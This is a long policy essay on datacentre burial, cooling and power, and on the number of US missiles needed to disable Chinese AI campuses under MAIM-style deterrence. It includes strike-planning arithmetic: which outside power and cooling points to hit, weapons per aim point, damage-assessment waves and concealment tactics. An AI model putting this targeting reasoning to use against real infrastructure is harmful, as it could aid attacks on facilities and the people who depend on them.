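A buried datacentre can still be disabled by destroying the power and cooling equipment its owner has to leave outside. Hendrycks and Khoja base their doubts about burial on the size of frontier datacentres and the heat they give off. To test the two separately, suppose the racks at a hypothetical site draw 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), the planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

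### Room for the racks

If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, the site needs about 7,700 racks. At three square metres each, including a share of the aisles, the racks take up about 23,000 square metres. Pumps, switchgear, batteries and network equipment might triple that to 70,000. A cavern 20 metres wide and 100 metres long has 2,000 square metres of floor, so the site would fit into 35 such caverns.

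Miners have already dug larger spaces than this. The former Lefdal mine in Norway, now a datacentre, has 75 chambers with a potential 120,000 square metres of floor, according to *Lefdal Underground Mine* in Baxtel's datacentre directory. The space needed for a given amount of power is also shrinking. BeBeez reports that Lefdal can house 300-kilowatt racks and is designing for 400. At 300 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt would need only about 3,300 racks.

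Size is a weaker argument against burying a datacentre than heat, because denser racks reduce the space it needs but not the heat it produces. A gigawatt of power produces a gigawatt of heat however tightly the owner packs the chips.

### Getting the heat out

It takes about 4,200 joules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so removing a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes a flow of about 24,000 kilograms, or 24 cubic metres, a second through the site. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so evaporative cooling needs much less water. Air carries very little heat, so air cooling needs an enormous flow.

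| Cooling method | Flow needed for 1 gigawatt | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10°C | 24 m³ a second | Intake and outlet in a river, lake or sea |
| Evaporation | 36,000 m³ of water a day | Cooling towers and their water supply |
| Air warmed by 10°C | About 83,000 m³ a second | Fans and coolers in the open |

Air cooling would defeat the purpose of a bunker, because even air moving at 10 metres a second would need openings with a total area larger than a football pitch. Evaporative cooling would use as much water as the homes of about 240,000 people (at 150 litres each a day), and its towers would have to stand in the open.

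River or sea water is the best choice for cooling a buried site. A tunnel about four metres in diameter can carry 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water flows at two metres a second, and the intake and outlet can both be under water. One Norwegian datacentre in a former military mountain site draws its cooling water from 100 metres down in a fjord, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). An intake at that depth would be much harder to hit from the air than a cooling tower. But the site has to be near plenty of water, which rules out much of China's dry interior.

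Storing the heat inside the mountain would gain very little time. A reservoir of 100,000 cubic metres, enough to fill five of the caverns if each is 10 metres high, would warm by 30 degrees in about three and a half hours. If an attacker blocked the outlets, the operators would have to shut down most of the chips the same day.

### Bringing the power in

A gigawatt datacentre normally gets its power through high-voltage lines that run above ground for many kilometres. The transformers can go underground. When Lefdal Mine Datacenter raised its grid supply from 20 to 80 megawatts, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, partly to protect them from drones (Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*). The pylons outside remain exposed, but crews can usually repair a line much faster than they can replace a large transformer.

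Buried generators could not easily take over. Diesel engines turn about 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so generating a gigawatt would take about 6,000 cubic metres of diesel a day. A week's supply would fill two caverns. The engines would add 1.5 gigawatts of heat, more than the chips give off, and would need well over 1,000 cubic metres of fresh air a second. A smaller set of generators could keep pumps and controls working and let the operators save a training run before shutting down.

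Underground hydroelectric stations are the best precedent for building this much electrical plant inside rock. Dinorwig in Wales has about 1.7 gigawatts of turbines inside a slate mountain and took about ten years to build, including work on its reservoirs. The Baihetan station in south-west China has 16 gigawatts in caverns on both sides of a river. These stations show that engineers can dig the halls and bring out the cables, but not whether anyone could cool a gigawatt of chips there, because a datacentre turns nearly all of its power into heat and a large generator only 1 or 2 per cent.

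They do show that water tunnels of the necessary size are routine. A station that generates a gigawatt from a 500-metre drop passes more than 200 cubic metres of water a second. If a state put a datacentre in the same mountain, the power lines between them could stay underground, and the water leaving the station would carry away all the datacentre's heat and warm by only about one degree. There is no public record of anyone building this at gigawatt scale, and the dam and water intake would still be exposed.

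### What owners have already buried

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that most underground datacentres occupy pre-existing caves, mines or shelters. Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, runs one about 30 metres below Stockholm in a civil defence bunker built in 1943, and is converting another in Gothenburg. In Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain rents out datacentre space in an old limestone mine.

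China's best-known buried datacentre is in Guizhou, a mountainous inland province, where the internet company Tencent dug five tunnels into a hill about 100 metres high. Each entrance is about 15 metres high and has two floors, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives the whole complex's capacity as 300,000 servers, with a sixth of them underground to hold the company's most important data. If each of the 50,000 underground servers draws between half a kilowatt and one kilowatt, together they use 25 to 50 megawatts. Tencent seems to have built the tunnels to protect its data, and left most of its computing power above ground.

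| Site | Underground space | Power | How it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | Up to 120,000 m², mostly unused | 37 MW operating, 43 MW under construction | Olivine mine |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Just over 30,000 m² | Perhaps 25–50 MW in the tunnels (estimate) | New tunnels |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | About 31,000 m² | No figure in the sources used here | Limestone mine |
| Invented frontier site | 70,000 m² | 1,000 MW | New caverns |

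Lefdal comes closest to a frontier site. Baxtel reports that its owners announced it in 2015 and opened it in 2017, and that 3i Infrastructure, an investment company, agreed this year to buy into it. It has 37 megawatts in operation, about 4% of a gigawatt. The halls under construction would bring it to about 8%, and the 200 megawatts given in Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* would bring it to 20%. Most of the mine is empty, so the obstacle is cooling rather than floor space. On one level, 12 heat exchangers can pass 90 megawatts of heat to water from the fjord. A gigawatt would take about 133 such units.

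Buried sites are small by current standards but would have been large a few years ago. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 30 megawatts, which is less than Lefdal already supplies. A state that could bury only 200 megawatts could still do the gigawatt site's work, but it would take five times as long. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how close its rivals were.

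### Cost and time

Burying a single gigawatt looks much cheaper than the several hundred billion dollars of total spending that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. Larry Hall, who sells converted missile silos in Kansas, says a nuclear-hardened underground datacentre costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one on the surface (Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). At that price, 70,000 square metres would cost about $1.5 billion. But Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound affordable, and the bunker builders Semafor interviewed for an earlier article cited no completed projects. Cooling equipment for a gigawatt would also cost far more than his price per square foot implies.

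Even so, excavation would probably be a small part of the total cost. Digging the 35 caverns means removing 700,000 cubic metres of rock, which would cost $700 million at $1,000 per cubic metre, a deliberately high guess. Bye's older estimate for a gigawatt site on the surface is about $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. If burial doubled the cost of the facility, it would raise the total by a third, to $40 billion. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably pay the extra $10 billion, even if a company might not.

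For an owner who already has a suitable mine, building underground might cost hardly any more than building on the surface. *The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2026), a presentation by Lefdal's chief commercial officer, puts the cost of building a 100-megawatt AI datacentre at 9 billion kroner, or roughly $900 million. Bye gives about $1 billion for a surface site of that size. Andersson's figure comes from sales material, and it excludes the cost of digging the mine, which miners abandoned long ago.

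Time is a more serious obstacle. Ten crews each removing 150 cubic metres of rock a day would need about 15 months to dig the caverns, and more time for access tunnels, lining and waterproofing, though the owner could install racks in the first caverns while crews dug the last. On the surface, Khazna, G42's datacentre company, enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about 12 months of announcing the Abu Dhabi campus, as Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports. Hall allows more than three years for a bunker, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site. Hendrycks and colleagues think a bunker could take three to five times as long as a surface site.

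A two-year delay could make a state lose the AGI race, so it would be more likely to start with surface sites and dig at the same time. Its first frontier datacentres would then be exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja's word "easily" is fair if the state needs the compute next year, but much less convincing if it starts digging five years ahead.

### Partial protection and the Gulf's plans

Most owners will never dig caverns, but they can still make their datacentres harder to attack. Gulf governments and companies have been considering how since the Iranian strikes of March 2026.

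The UAE has gone furthest, at least in its plans. Six people familiar with them told Reuters in September that the country was revising the design of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. Most of the project will now probably be a network of sites around the country, according to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials were considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors and jammers, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final.

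EnterpriseAM reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company, and G42 have announced plans to harden their sites without giving details. Analysts there list jammers and nets as the cheaper defences against drones, and interceptors and underground halls as the expensive ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warns that hardening makes the business case for building in the Gulf look weaker.

The partial measures protect against different things.

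- A concrete shell against small warheads has to be part of the design from the start. A roof one metre thick weighs about 2.4 tonnes per square metre, far more than a warehouse frame can carry. It also can't cover air-cooled equipment, which needs open air, and Khazna has put equipment on its roofs.
- Owners can add earth banks and blast walls to existing sites. They suit transformers and generators, where fragments from a near miss can do as much harm as a direct hit.
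- Spare cooling and power make a functional kill harder. Suppose the gigawatt site has 12 separate cooling groups of 100 megawatts each. An attacker that destroys two leaves it at full power, and one that destroys five leaves 700 megawatts of chips running. If one pumping station serves all 12 groups, the spares are useless once it fails.
- Spare parts in a tunnel shorten the repair. A stored transformer could replace a wait of more than two years with the weeks or months needed to move and connect it.

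Spreading a project over smaller sites also makes it easier to bury. A 200-megawatt site needs only about five cubic metres of cooling water a second and seven of the caverns, which means many more mines and hillsides would be suitable. But the developer then has to split each training run across several sites or accept smaller runs.

Other proposals would avoid the danger by moving work abroad. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) raises the idea of "digital embassies", servers in one country that are governed by another country's laws. Mediafax's *Războiul schimbă strategia globală pentru centrele de date* says Estonia pioneered this by keeping state data in Luxembourg. This works for storing records, but China could hardly put its most important AI project on foreign soil.

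### Could anyone keep it secret?

Outside researchers already find and measure large AI datacentres without classified information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines satellite images with company statements, press reports and data on chips. It also estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. For example, a campus with 500 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat would be built for about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* marks substations, backup power and cooling on dated images so that readers can follow the construction.

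Burial would hide much of this equipment, but the construction would reveal the site. The 700,000 cubic metres of rock would swell to about a million once broken up. A heap 10 metres high would cover 10 hectares. Moving the rock within 15 months would take about 200 loads a day in 20-tonne trucks. A state could use the rock in a nearby road or dam project, or avoid most of the digging by taking over an old mine.

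The heat is harder to disguise. Infrared satellites can detect warm water spreading from an outlet, as they can at power stations. If the owner mixed the outflow with ten times as much cold water, it would be only about one degree warmer than its surroundings, and releasing it at depth would make it harder still to detect. It would be simpler to build beside a coal or nuclear power station, where observers already expect warm water and heavy power lines.

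Power lines reveal that a site uses a lot of electricity, but not what the electricity is for. An aluminium smelter that makes about 600,000 tonnes a year also draws about a gigawatt, and China has many large smelters. Chinese planners could describe a new substation as part of an ordinary industrial project. Analysts would then look for inconsistencies, such as a smelter that received no raw material.

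Chip purchases show the scale of a programme better than its location. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that a 92-megawatt Norwegian site will have the computing power of about 265,000 H100 chips by the end of the year. At that ratio, a gigawatt site would have the equivalent of about 2.9 million. A buyer could hardly hide an order that size from its suppliers or from the governments that watch them. But once the chips were in the country, trucks could deliver them to any of dozens of buildings. If China made the chips itself, foreign analysts would have to estimate how many its factories produced.

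Iran's experience at Fordow suggests that a hidden datacentre would not stay secret for long. American, British and French leaders revealed the enrichment plant there in September 2009, while Iran was still building it, even though a centrifuge hall uses only a tiny fraction of a gigawatt and gives off little heat. China is larger and harder to spy on than Iran, but having to hide a datacentre's excavated rock, heat, power supply and chips would give it many more chances to make a mistake.

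### Finding the site that matters

Hiding what a datacentre does is much easier than hiding the building. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, and the two kinds of work look the same from above. Outsiders can struggle to establish even who owns or uses a site, including at commercial projects in an open country where nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Epoch AI describes the Narvik chips as "likely" belonging to Nscale and "likely" used by Microsoft. At another site in Norway, images clearly show new land clearing, but Epoch has no confirmation of who the expansion is for.

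Electricity use may offer clues to a hidden datacentre. Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips started or stopped together. A spy with access to grid data might recognise the pattern, although an operator could smooth it out with batteries. An attacker would probably learn far more from a human source inside the project, or from access to its computers, than from any image.

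The information would also go out of date quickly. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy in about 20 minutes. If the developer had a second suitable cluster, it could move the training run there after the attacker's last intelligence report and before the missiles arrived.

Ordinary datacentres make the best decoys, because they are real and pay for themselves. Suppose a state has five similar campuses and does its decisive training at one of them. An attacker that cannot tell them apart has a 40 per cent chance of hitting the right one if it destroys two, and still only an 80 per cent chance if it destroys four.

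An empty decoy is less attractive because it would have to use real electricity to mislead an analyst who measures heat and power. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of heaters would cost $1.2 million a day to run, or about $440 million a year. That is cheap next to $30 billion of chips and buildings, but the heaters would use power that the state probably needed for its real datacentres. False tunnel entrances and dummy cooling units cost much less and could lead an attacker to waste weapons on them, but they would not fool anyone who had watched the construction from the start.

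Concealment could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race to build heavily hardened datacentres would invite panic, and they would prefer that states verify chip locations and inspect each other's datacentres. A rival that knew about one buried site might suspect that there were others. If it decided to attack, it would have reason to plan strikes on every large campus in the country, including those that only served customers.

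## How much force would an attack on China's datacentres take?

A few US ships or a single submarine could probably launch enough missiles for a raid on one Chinese datacentre. Attacking every large AI campus in China might take most of the long-range missiles the United States has left. No official public estimate exists for either attack, so the calculation below uses an invented site and round numbers.

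### The arithmetic for one site

Let p be the chance that one launched weapon gets past the defences, works properly and disables its aim point. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that n weapons all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker who wants a chance P of disabling the aim point therefore needs

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

weapons, where ln is the natural logarithm. The answer has to be rounded up, because nobody can fire a fifth of a missile.

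Suppose the site has 40 aim points, and the attacker wants a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one. Suppose also that nine weapons in ten work properly, and that a weapon that works and arrives has an 80 per cent chance of disabling its aim point. If half the weapons get through the defences, p is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.36. The formula gives 5.2, so the attacker needs six weapons for each aim point and 240 for the site.

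Disabling the campus takes fewer weapons than destroying it. If the whole campus depends on power and cooling equipment at eight of the 40 aim points, the attacker needs 48 weapons to disable it. The table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker defences, and for 30 identical sites.

| Share of weapons that get through | Weapons per aim point | One site, all 40 aim points | One site, 8 aim points | 30 sites, all aim points | 30 sites, 8 aim points each |
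|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 120 | 24 | 3,600 | 720 |
| 50% | 6 | 240 | 48 | 7,200 | 1,440 |
| 20% | 15 | 600 | 120 | 18,000 | 3,600 |

Six weapons at each of the eight aim points would give the attacker at least a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one of them, but only about a 57 per cent chance of disabling all eight. One surviving substation or cooling plant might keep part of the campus running. To have a 90 per cent chance of disabling all eight, the attacker would need ten weapons at each, or 80 in total.

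The formula also assumes that the same share of weapons gets through however many the attacker sends, but a real defence can run out of capacity. The toy defence described earlier destroys 42 weapons in any raid of more than 48, so it would destroy most of a 48-weapon attack. Against it, the attacker would need about 72 weapons instead of 48 to stop the site, but only about 160 instead of 240 to wreck all of it. Small raids are therefore harder than in the table, and large ones may be easier.

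Weapons in the same salvo can also fail for the same reason. Jamming that throws one missile off course may do the same to the next five, and extra missiles will not help if the attacker has mistaken a warehouse for a substation.

### Which assumption matters most

The number of weapons needed for one site depends most on what share of them get through and on whether the aim is to wreck the site or stop it operating. Either can change the total by a factor of five. The other inputs matter less. If a hit had only a 40 per cent chance of disabling its aim point, the total would rise from 240 weapons to 480. Requiring 99 per cent confidence at each aim point would instead raise it to 440, and cutting reliability from 90 to 80 per cent would leave it at 240 after rounding.

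The share of weapons that get through could fall below 20 per cent. The UAE says about 6 per cent of Iran's drones got through its defences. At that rate the attacker would need 53 weapons for each aim point, or 424 to stop one site. American cruise missiles are harder to shoot down than Iran's Shahed drones, but China's defences are larger than the UAE's.

The force needed for a campaign depends most on the number of sites, because that number multiplies every other factor. Nobody outside China knows it to within a factor of ten.

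### How many sites?

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese developers had announced more than 500 AI datacentre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. But many stood largely idle, and most were probably far too small to train frontier models, so an attacker's target list would be much shorter.

There is some evidence that the chips are more concentrated than the buildings. In July 2025 Bloomberg examined planning and tender documents for about three dozen projects in western China, whose developers hoped to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, most of them in a single compound. Bloomberg could not show that the developers had obtained the chips.

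In 2025, China had about 15 per cent of the computing power recorded in Epoch AI's database of AI clusters, and the United States had about 75 per cent. Epoch estimated that the database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It may have missed some of China's largest clusters, particularly if their owners wanted to avoid attention from American export-control officials.

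These figures are more than a year old, and China has kept building. They are consistent with most of the compute that matters being in ten large sites, or in several dozen. Thirty is a round number within that range, not an estimate. If half the weapons get through, stopping ten sites would take 480 weapons, and stopping 150 would take 7,200, the same number as wrecking 30 completely.

The force needed also depends on whether the attacker wants only to interrupt one training run or also to hit every cluster that could continue it.

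### Buried sites

Missiles of this kind cannot penetrate a deep bunker. Suppose China puts one frontier datacentre under 80 metres of rock, and the United States knows of two straight shafts leading down to it. Repeating the method used at Fordow would take 12 GBU-57s. Each B-2 carries two, so six bombers would have to reach the site.

The United States has 19 B-2s, but in recent years only a little over half, or about ten, have been fit to fly at any given time. If each had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the target, planners would have to send eight to be reasonably confident (96 per cent) that six would arrive. At 80 per cent, they would have to send nine. An attack on one buried site could therefore use nearly every available B-2. Three such sites would require 36 bombs, and Boeing is reported to have built 20.

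Destroying all the chips looks infeasible if the caverns have no shafts. The attacker would need seven to ten GBU-57s for each hole and one hole for each of the 35 caverns in the earlier gigawatt example, or 245 to 350 bombs in total. If it instead targeted the power lines, water intakes and entrances, and there were eight of these in total, it would again need 48 ordinary missiles.

The B-21, a new stealth bomber, will not change this soon. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 and expects the first to reach an operational base in 2027. The B-21 is smaller than the B-2 and may be unable to carry the GBU-57, so it may have to wait until that bomb's lighter successor is ready.

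### Getting there, and checking the damage

The totals so far include only weapons aimed at the datacentre. The attacker may also have to suppress air defences along the way. If a safe route to an inland site requires disabling 50 radars, missile batteries and command posts, at six weapons each, that adds 300 weapons, more than the 240 needed to wreck the site itself. Serbia's mobile batteries suggest that six may be too few. But one route could serve several sites, so the number of weapons needed for suppression would not rise in proportion to the number of sites.

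Bombers flying over China would need many escorts and tankers, unlike cruise missiles fired from submarines. The seven B-2s that bombed Fordow and Natanz were part of a force of about 125 aircraft. The US Air Force has more than 400 tankers, enough to support several raids of that size, but it could not send them all because fighters, patrol aircraft and transports across the Pacific would need fuel at the same time.

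Good damage assessment would save weapons. Instead of firing six missiles at each of the 40 aim points, the attacker could fire three, check the results, and fire three more at those still working. The first wave would use 120 missiles and the second about 31, so about 150 missiles would have the same effect as 240. But the defenders would be alert by the second wave. If only 20 per cent of the second wave's missiles got through, three missiles would have a 37 per cent chance of disabling a surviving aim point, compared with 74 per cent in the first wave.

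The attacker may also misjudge the damage, since a hole in a roof does not show whether the racks below still work. It is easier to tell whether a site has stopped running, because a gigawatt campus gives off very little heat once it shuts down. The attacker could use satellites to watch for that heat to return, and so know when to strike again.

### Missiles left after the Iran war

The American missiles that matter most here are the Tomahawk, which ships and submarines fire, and the JASSM, which aircraft carry. The extended-range JASSM has a published range of more than 900 km. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an analysis of American missile stocks at the ceasefire with Iran in April 2026, reports that American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs in 39 days.

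American missile stocks are classified, so analysts estimate them from budget documents. Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) puts the pre-war stock of JASSMs at 4,400, which would have left about 3,300 at the ceasefire. Public estimates of the pre-war Tomahawk stock mostly fall between 3,000 and 4,000, so perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 remained. The combined total is between 5,000 and 6,500 missiles to cover all American commitments worldwide.

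Stocks may have fallen since. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) updated the CSIS analysis in November. According to a summary by the Russian news agency Interfax, the United States has used between a third and two-thirds of its key munitions in the campaign and later operations. Park thinks the United States has enough left to resume fighting Iran but has serious concerns about China. Most of the weapons it still has in large numbers have a range of less than 450 km.

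On paper, the remaining missiles could stop all 30 sites. That would take 1,440 missiles if 50 per cent got through the defences, or 3,600, most of the stock, if 20 per cent did. They could not wreck all 30 sites in either case.

Datacentres far inland would be harder to attack. A bomber that launches a JASSM 600 km off the coast can hit targets only about 300 km inland, and since 2022 the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build datacentres in the west and north, where electricity is cheaper. If 20 of the 30 sites were beyond the JASSM's reach, stopping those 20 would take 960 Tomahawks if half got through China's defences, or 2,400 if only a fifth did. The United States might not have more than 2,400. Tomahawks launched from the same distance could reach only about 1,000 km inland.

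Missile production is a tighter constraint than money. At CSIS's price of $2.6 million each, 7,200 JASSMs would cost about $19 billion, less than the $30 billion estimated earlier for one gigawatt campus. The Pentagon asked for $70.5 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget, with a 188 per cent increase for missile procurement. In Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026), experts said this was far more than industry could produce. The request also does not cover the whole shortfall, because officials drew it up before the war, as the Pentagon's acting comptroller admitted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*.

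Missile production takes years to increase. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) puts Tomahawk output at under 200 a year, against a goal of more than 1,000, and notes that the 2027 budget request is for 785. CSIS calculates that about 52 months pass between a budget request and the last delivery, so many of those missiles might not arrive until around 2030. JASSM stocks should recover sooner. CSIS expects them to return to their pre-war level by mid-2027, according to *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (Axios, 2026).

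CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, which draws partly on wargames, judges that even the pre-war level was too low for a long war with China. Returning to that level would therefore leave little to spare for datacentres.

### Could cheap missiles fill the gap?

The Pentagon is trying to buy simpler weapons in much larger numbers. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) describes agreements made in May to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* says these programmes are meant to move at commercial speed and avoid the Tomahawk's long lead times.

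*Out of Ammo*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations (Doshi, Dumbacher et al., 2026), argues that cheap weapons are the only realistic way to add much combat power within two years. This claim mainly concerns defending Taiwan, where many of the targets would be ships and aircraft. A datacentre 1,000 km inland is a more difficult target for a small missile.

If 20 per cent of the cheap missiles get through, and their smaller warheads have only a 40 per cent chance of disabling an aim point, the attacker would need 31 missiles for each aim point, or 248 to stop one site and 7,440 to stop 30. An order for 10,000 missiles would be enough if they had the range and the United States used three-quarters of them on datacentres.

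The LUCAS drone, the cheapest existing option, falls well short of what an attack would need. The United States copied it from Iran's Shahed. It costs $35,000 and flies about 800 km, but CSIS gives its warhead as only 40 pounds (18 kg). It might damage a transformer or a cooling unit at a site near the coast, but it could not reach most of the interior from a ship 600 km offshore.

### Ships, bombers and bases

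A stored missile can't be fired until it is loaded onto a launcher. CSIS estimates that a destroyer or cruiser usually carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks. One of the Navy's guided-missile submarines can carry 154, enough to fire 48 at each of three sites. The more than 1,000 Tomahawks fired at Iran over 39 days may have been nearly all those available in the region. An attack on 30 sites at once would need over 400 more than that, all in position on the same day.

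The Navy would then struggle to repeat the attack, because its ships cannot yet reload these missiles at sea. They have to return to port, which takes several weeks, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Chapter 6* (2026). The same assessment lists ports, airfields and depots among the places China would attack to stop American forces from continuing to fight.

Bombers can reload faster if their bases survive. The United States has about 75 B-52s, which can each carry 20 JASSMs, and 45 B-1s, which can each carry 24. If half of these bombers flew together, they could launch about 1,300 missiles. Neither aircraft is stealthy, so they would have to launch from well outside China's defences, and their missiles would mostly reach sites near the coast.

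Guam, about 3,000 km from China, is the most useful American bomber base in the western Pacific, but many Chinese missiles can reach it. These include the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had 3,450 missiles of all ranges, including 550 DF-26s (The Washington Times, 2026). Fein (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation, believes that China could put the island's air base out of action in the first days of a war.

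Fein also describes a circular problem. Attacks on Chinese missile launchers would reduce the number of missiles reaching American bases, but the bases need enough interceptors to survive until those attacks take effect. Carlton Haelig's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, which CNAS published on 7 October 2026, finds that the Iran war used up more than half of the United States' high-end missile interceptors. Stocks were already low before the war. The Army's chief of staff warned in December 2025 that Patriot and THAAD stocks would stay low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

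American forces could hardly count on destroying the launchers quickly. Much of Iran's missile force survived months of attacks (Homeland Security News Wire, *America Cannot Destroy Iran's Missiles. China's Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*), and China's is larger and more sophisticated. Bombers could still fly from the American mainland, as the B-2s did in 2025, but the round trip takes more than a day and a half, so each could attack far less often.

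### The competing demands of a war over Taiwan

Published wargames roughly indicate how many missiles the United States would want for other purposes. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham of CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The United States and its allies usually stopped the invasion, but typically lost hundreds of aircraft, most of them on the ground. In a related CSIS study, Seth Jones counted more than 5,000 American long-range missiles used in the first three weeks, including about 4,000 JASSMs.

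That is nearly all the United States may have left. A campaign against datacentres at the start of such a war would divert missiles from invasion ships and the airfields supporting them. Wrecking each AI site would take 240 missiles, about 5 per cent of the number used in the wargame's three weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* suggests that the target list in a war with China could be ten times as long as in Iran, where American forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

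The comparison would be less severe if China did not invade Taiwan, because the United States could use more of its stock on the datacentres. It would still have to keep enough back in case the attack started a wider war. A president who believed that AGI would decide the balance of power might also accept a much weaker defence of Taiwan to stop China from building it, which the wargames do not assume.

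### One raid or a campaign

A surprise raid on one or two sites would be similar in scale to strikes the United States has already carried out. Stopping two Chinese sites would take 96 missiles if half got through, which would hardly affect the American stockpile. The 2018 attack on Syria used 105 missiles. The United States fired 24 Tomahawks during the twelve-day war of June 2025 and several dozen JASSMs in its raid on Venezuela in January 2026, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

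Surprise would also help the missiles get through. In peacetime, some batteries near a datacentre might be switched off or out of position, and few crews would be ready to fire within a minute. A submarine could approach without the visible build-up of tankers and bombers that usually comes before a war. These advantages make it more plausible that half the missiles in the opening raid would get through, though there is no direct evidence for any figure.

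After the first strikes, China would put its defences on alert and could send more batteries to the remaining sites. If the share of missiles getting through fell from 50 to 20 per cent, stopping a site would take 120 missiles instead of 48. An attacker that began with two sites and left the others for later might therefore need more missiles for each remaining site.

Hitting 30 sites at once would preserve surprise but require a force too large to hide easily. Dozens of ships, submarines and bombers would have to launch at least 1,440 missiles within a short time, and more if planners also wanted to suppress China's defences. China would have a fair chance of noticing the preparations, and could then alert its crews or attack the bases and ships first.

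The United States would also have to keep enough missiles to strike sites again after China restored them. If China restored the same site every month and each new strike took 48 missiles, the United States would need 576 missiles a year for that site alone. At current production, a year's output of Tomahawks would cover about four of those strikes.

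## Could China or another state strike American datacentres?

Few countries can reach the American interior with conventional weapons, but those that can would meet little resistance there. American weapons could reach China more easily but would meet stronger defences. China's ability to strike the United States matters to MAIM, the proposed deterrence by sabotage, because MAIM relies on the country that is behind being able to threaten the leader. China has far less AI compute than the United States, so it would have more reason to strike, but it is less able to.

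American sites are also growing. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, list planned campuses of 7.2 gigawatts in Montana and 11 gigawatts in Texas, so one campus could use as much power as 11 of the hypothetical one-gigawatt sites. They believe that being on home soil protects most American and Chinese datacentres from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

### Weapons that can cross the Pacific

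The Department of War publishes maximum ranges for China's conventional weapons. An H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles can hit targets up to 5,500 km from its base, and the DF-27 ballistic missile has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. The table compares these ranges with distances from the north-eastern corner of China, the part nearest to North America.

| City | Distance | H-6 bomber (5,500 km) | DF-27 (8,000 km) |
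|---|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 4,800 km | In range | In range |
| Seattle | 7,000 km | Out of range | In range |
| Dallas | 9,700 km | Out of range | Out of range |
| Washington, DC | 9,800 km | Out of range | Out of range |

The DF-27 is the newest of these threats. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, calls China the first country publicly assessed to have fielded a conventional intercontinental ballistic missile. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the only part of the continental United States the missile can reach is the north-west. That region has many datacentres, but Texas and Virginia have more. One version of the DF-27 is an anti-ship missile, which suggests that China could make it accurate enough to hit a large building. There is no public count of China's DF-27s.

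Bombers are a weaker threat. China's H-6 would need refuelling or a base in Russia to get within range of the continental United States. Chinese and Russian bombers flew together near Alaska for the first time in July 2024, and American and Canadian fighters intercepted them. China is developing a stealth bomber with a longer range.

Submarines could get much closer. In its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon expected Chinese submarines to gain land-attack cruise missiles soon, but the 2025 edition's table of fielded conventional weapons doesn't include any submarine-launched ones. A submarine 500 km offshore could hit targets 1,000 to 1,500 km inland if it carried a missile with the 1,500 to 2,000 km range of China's ground-launched CJ-10. From the Pacific, that would cover the western states but not the Midwest or the east coast.

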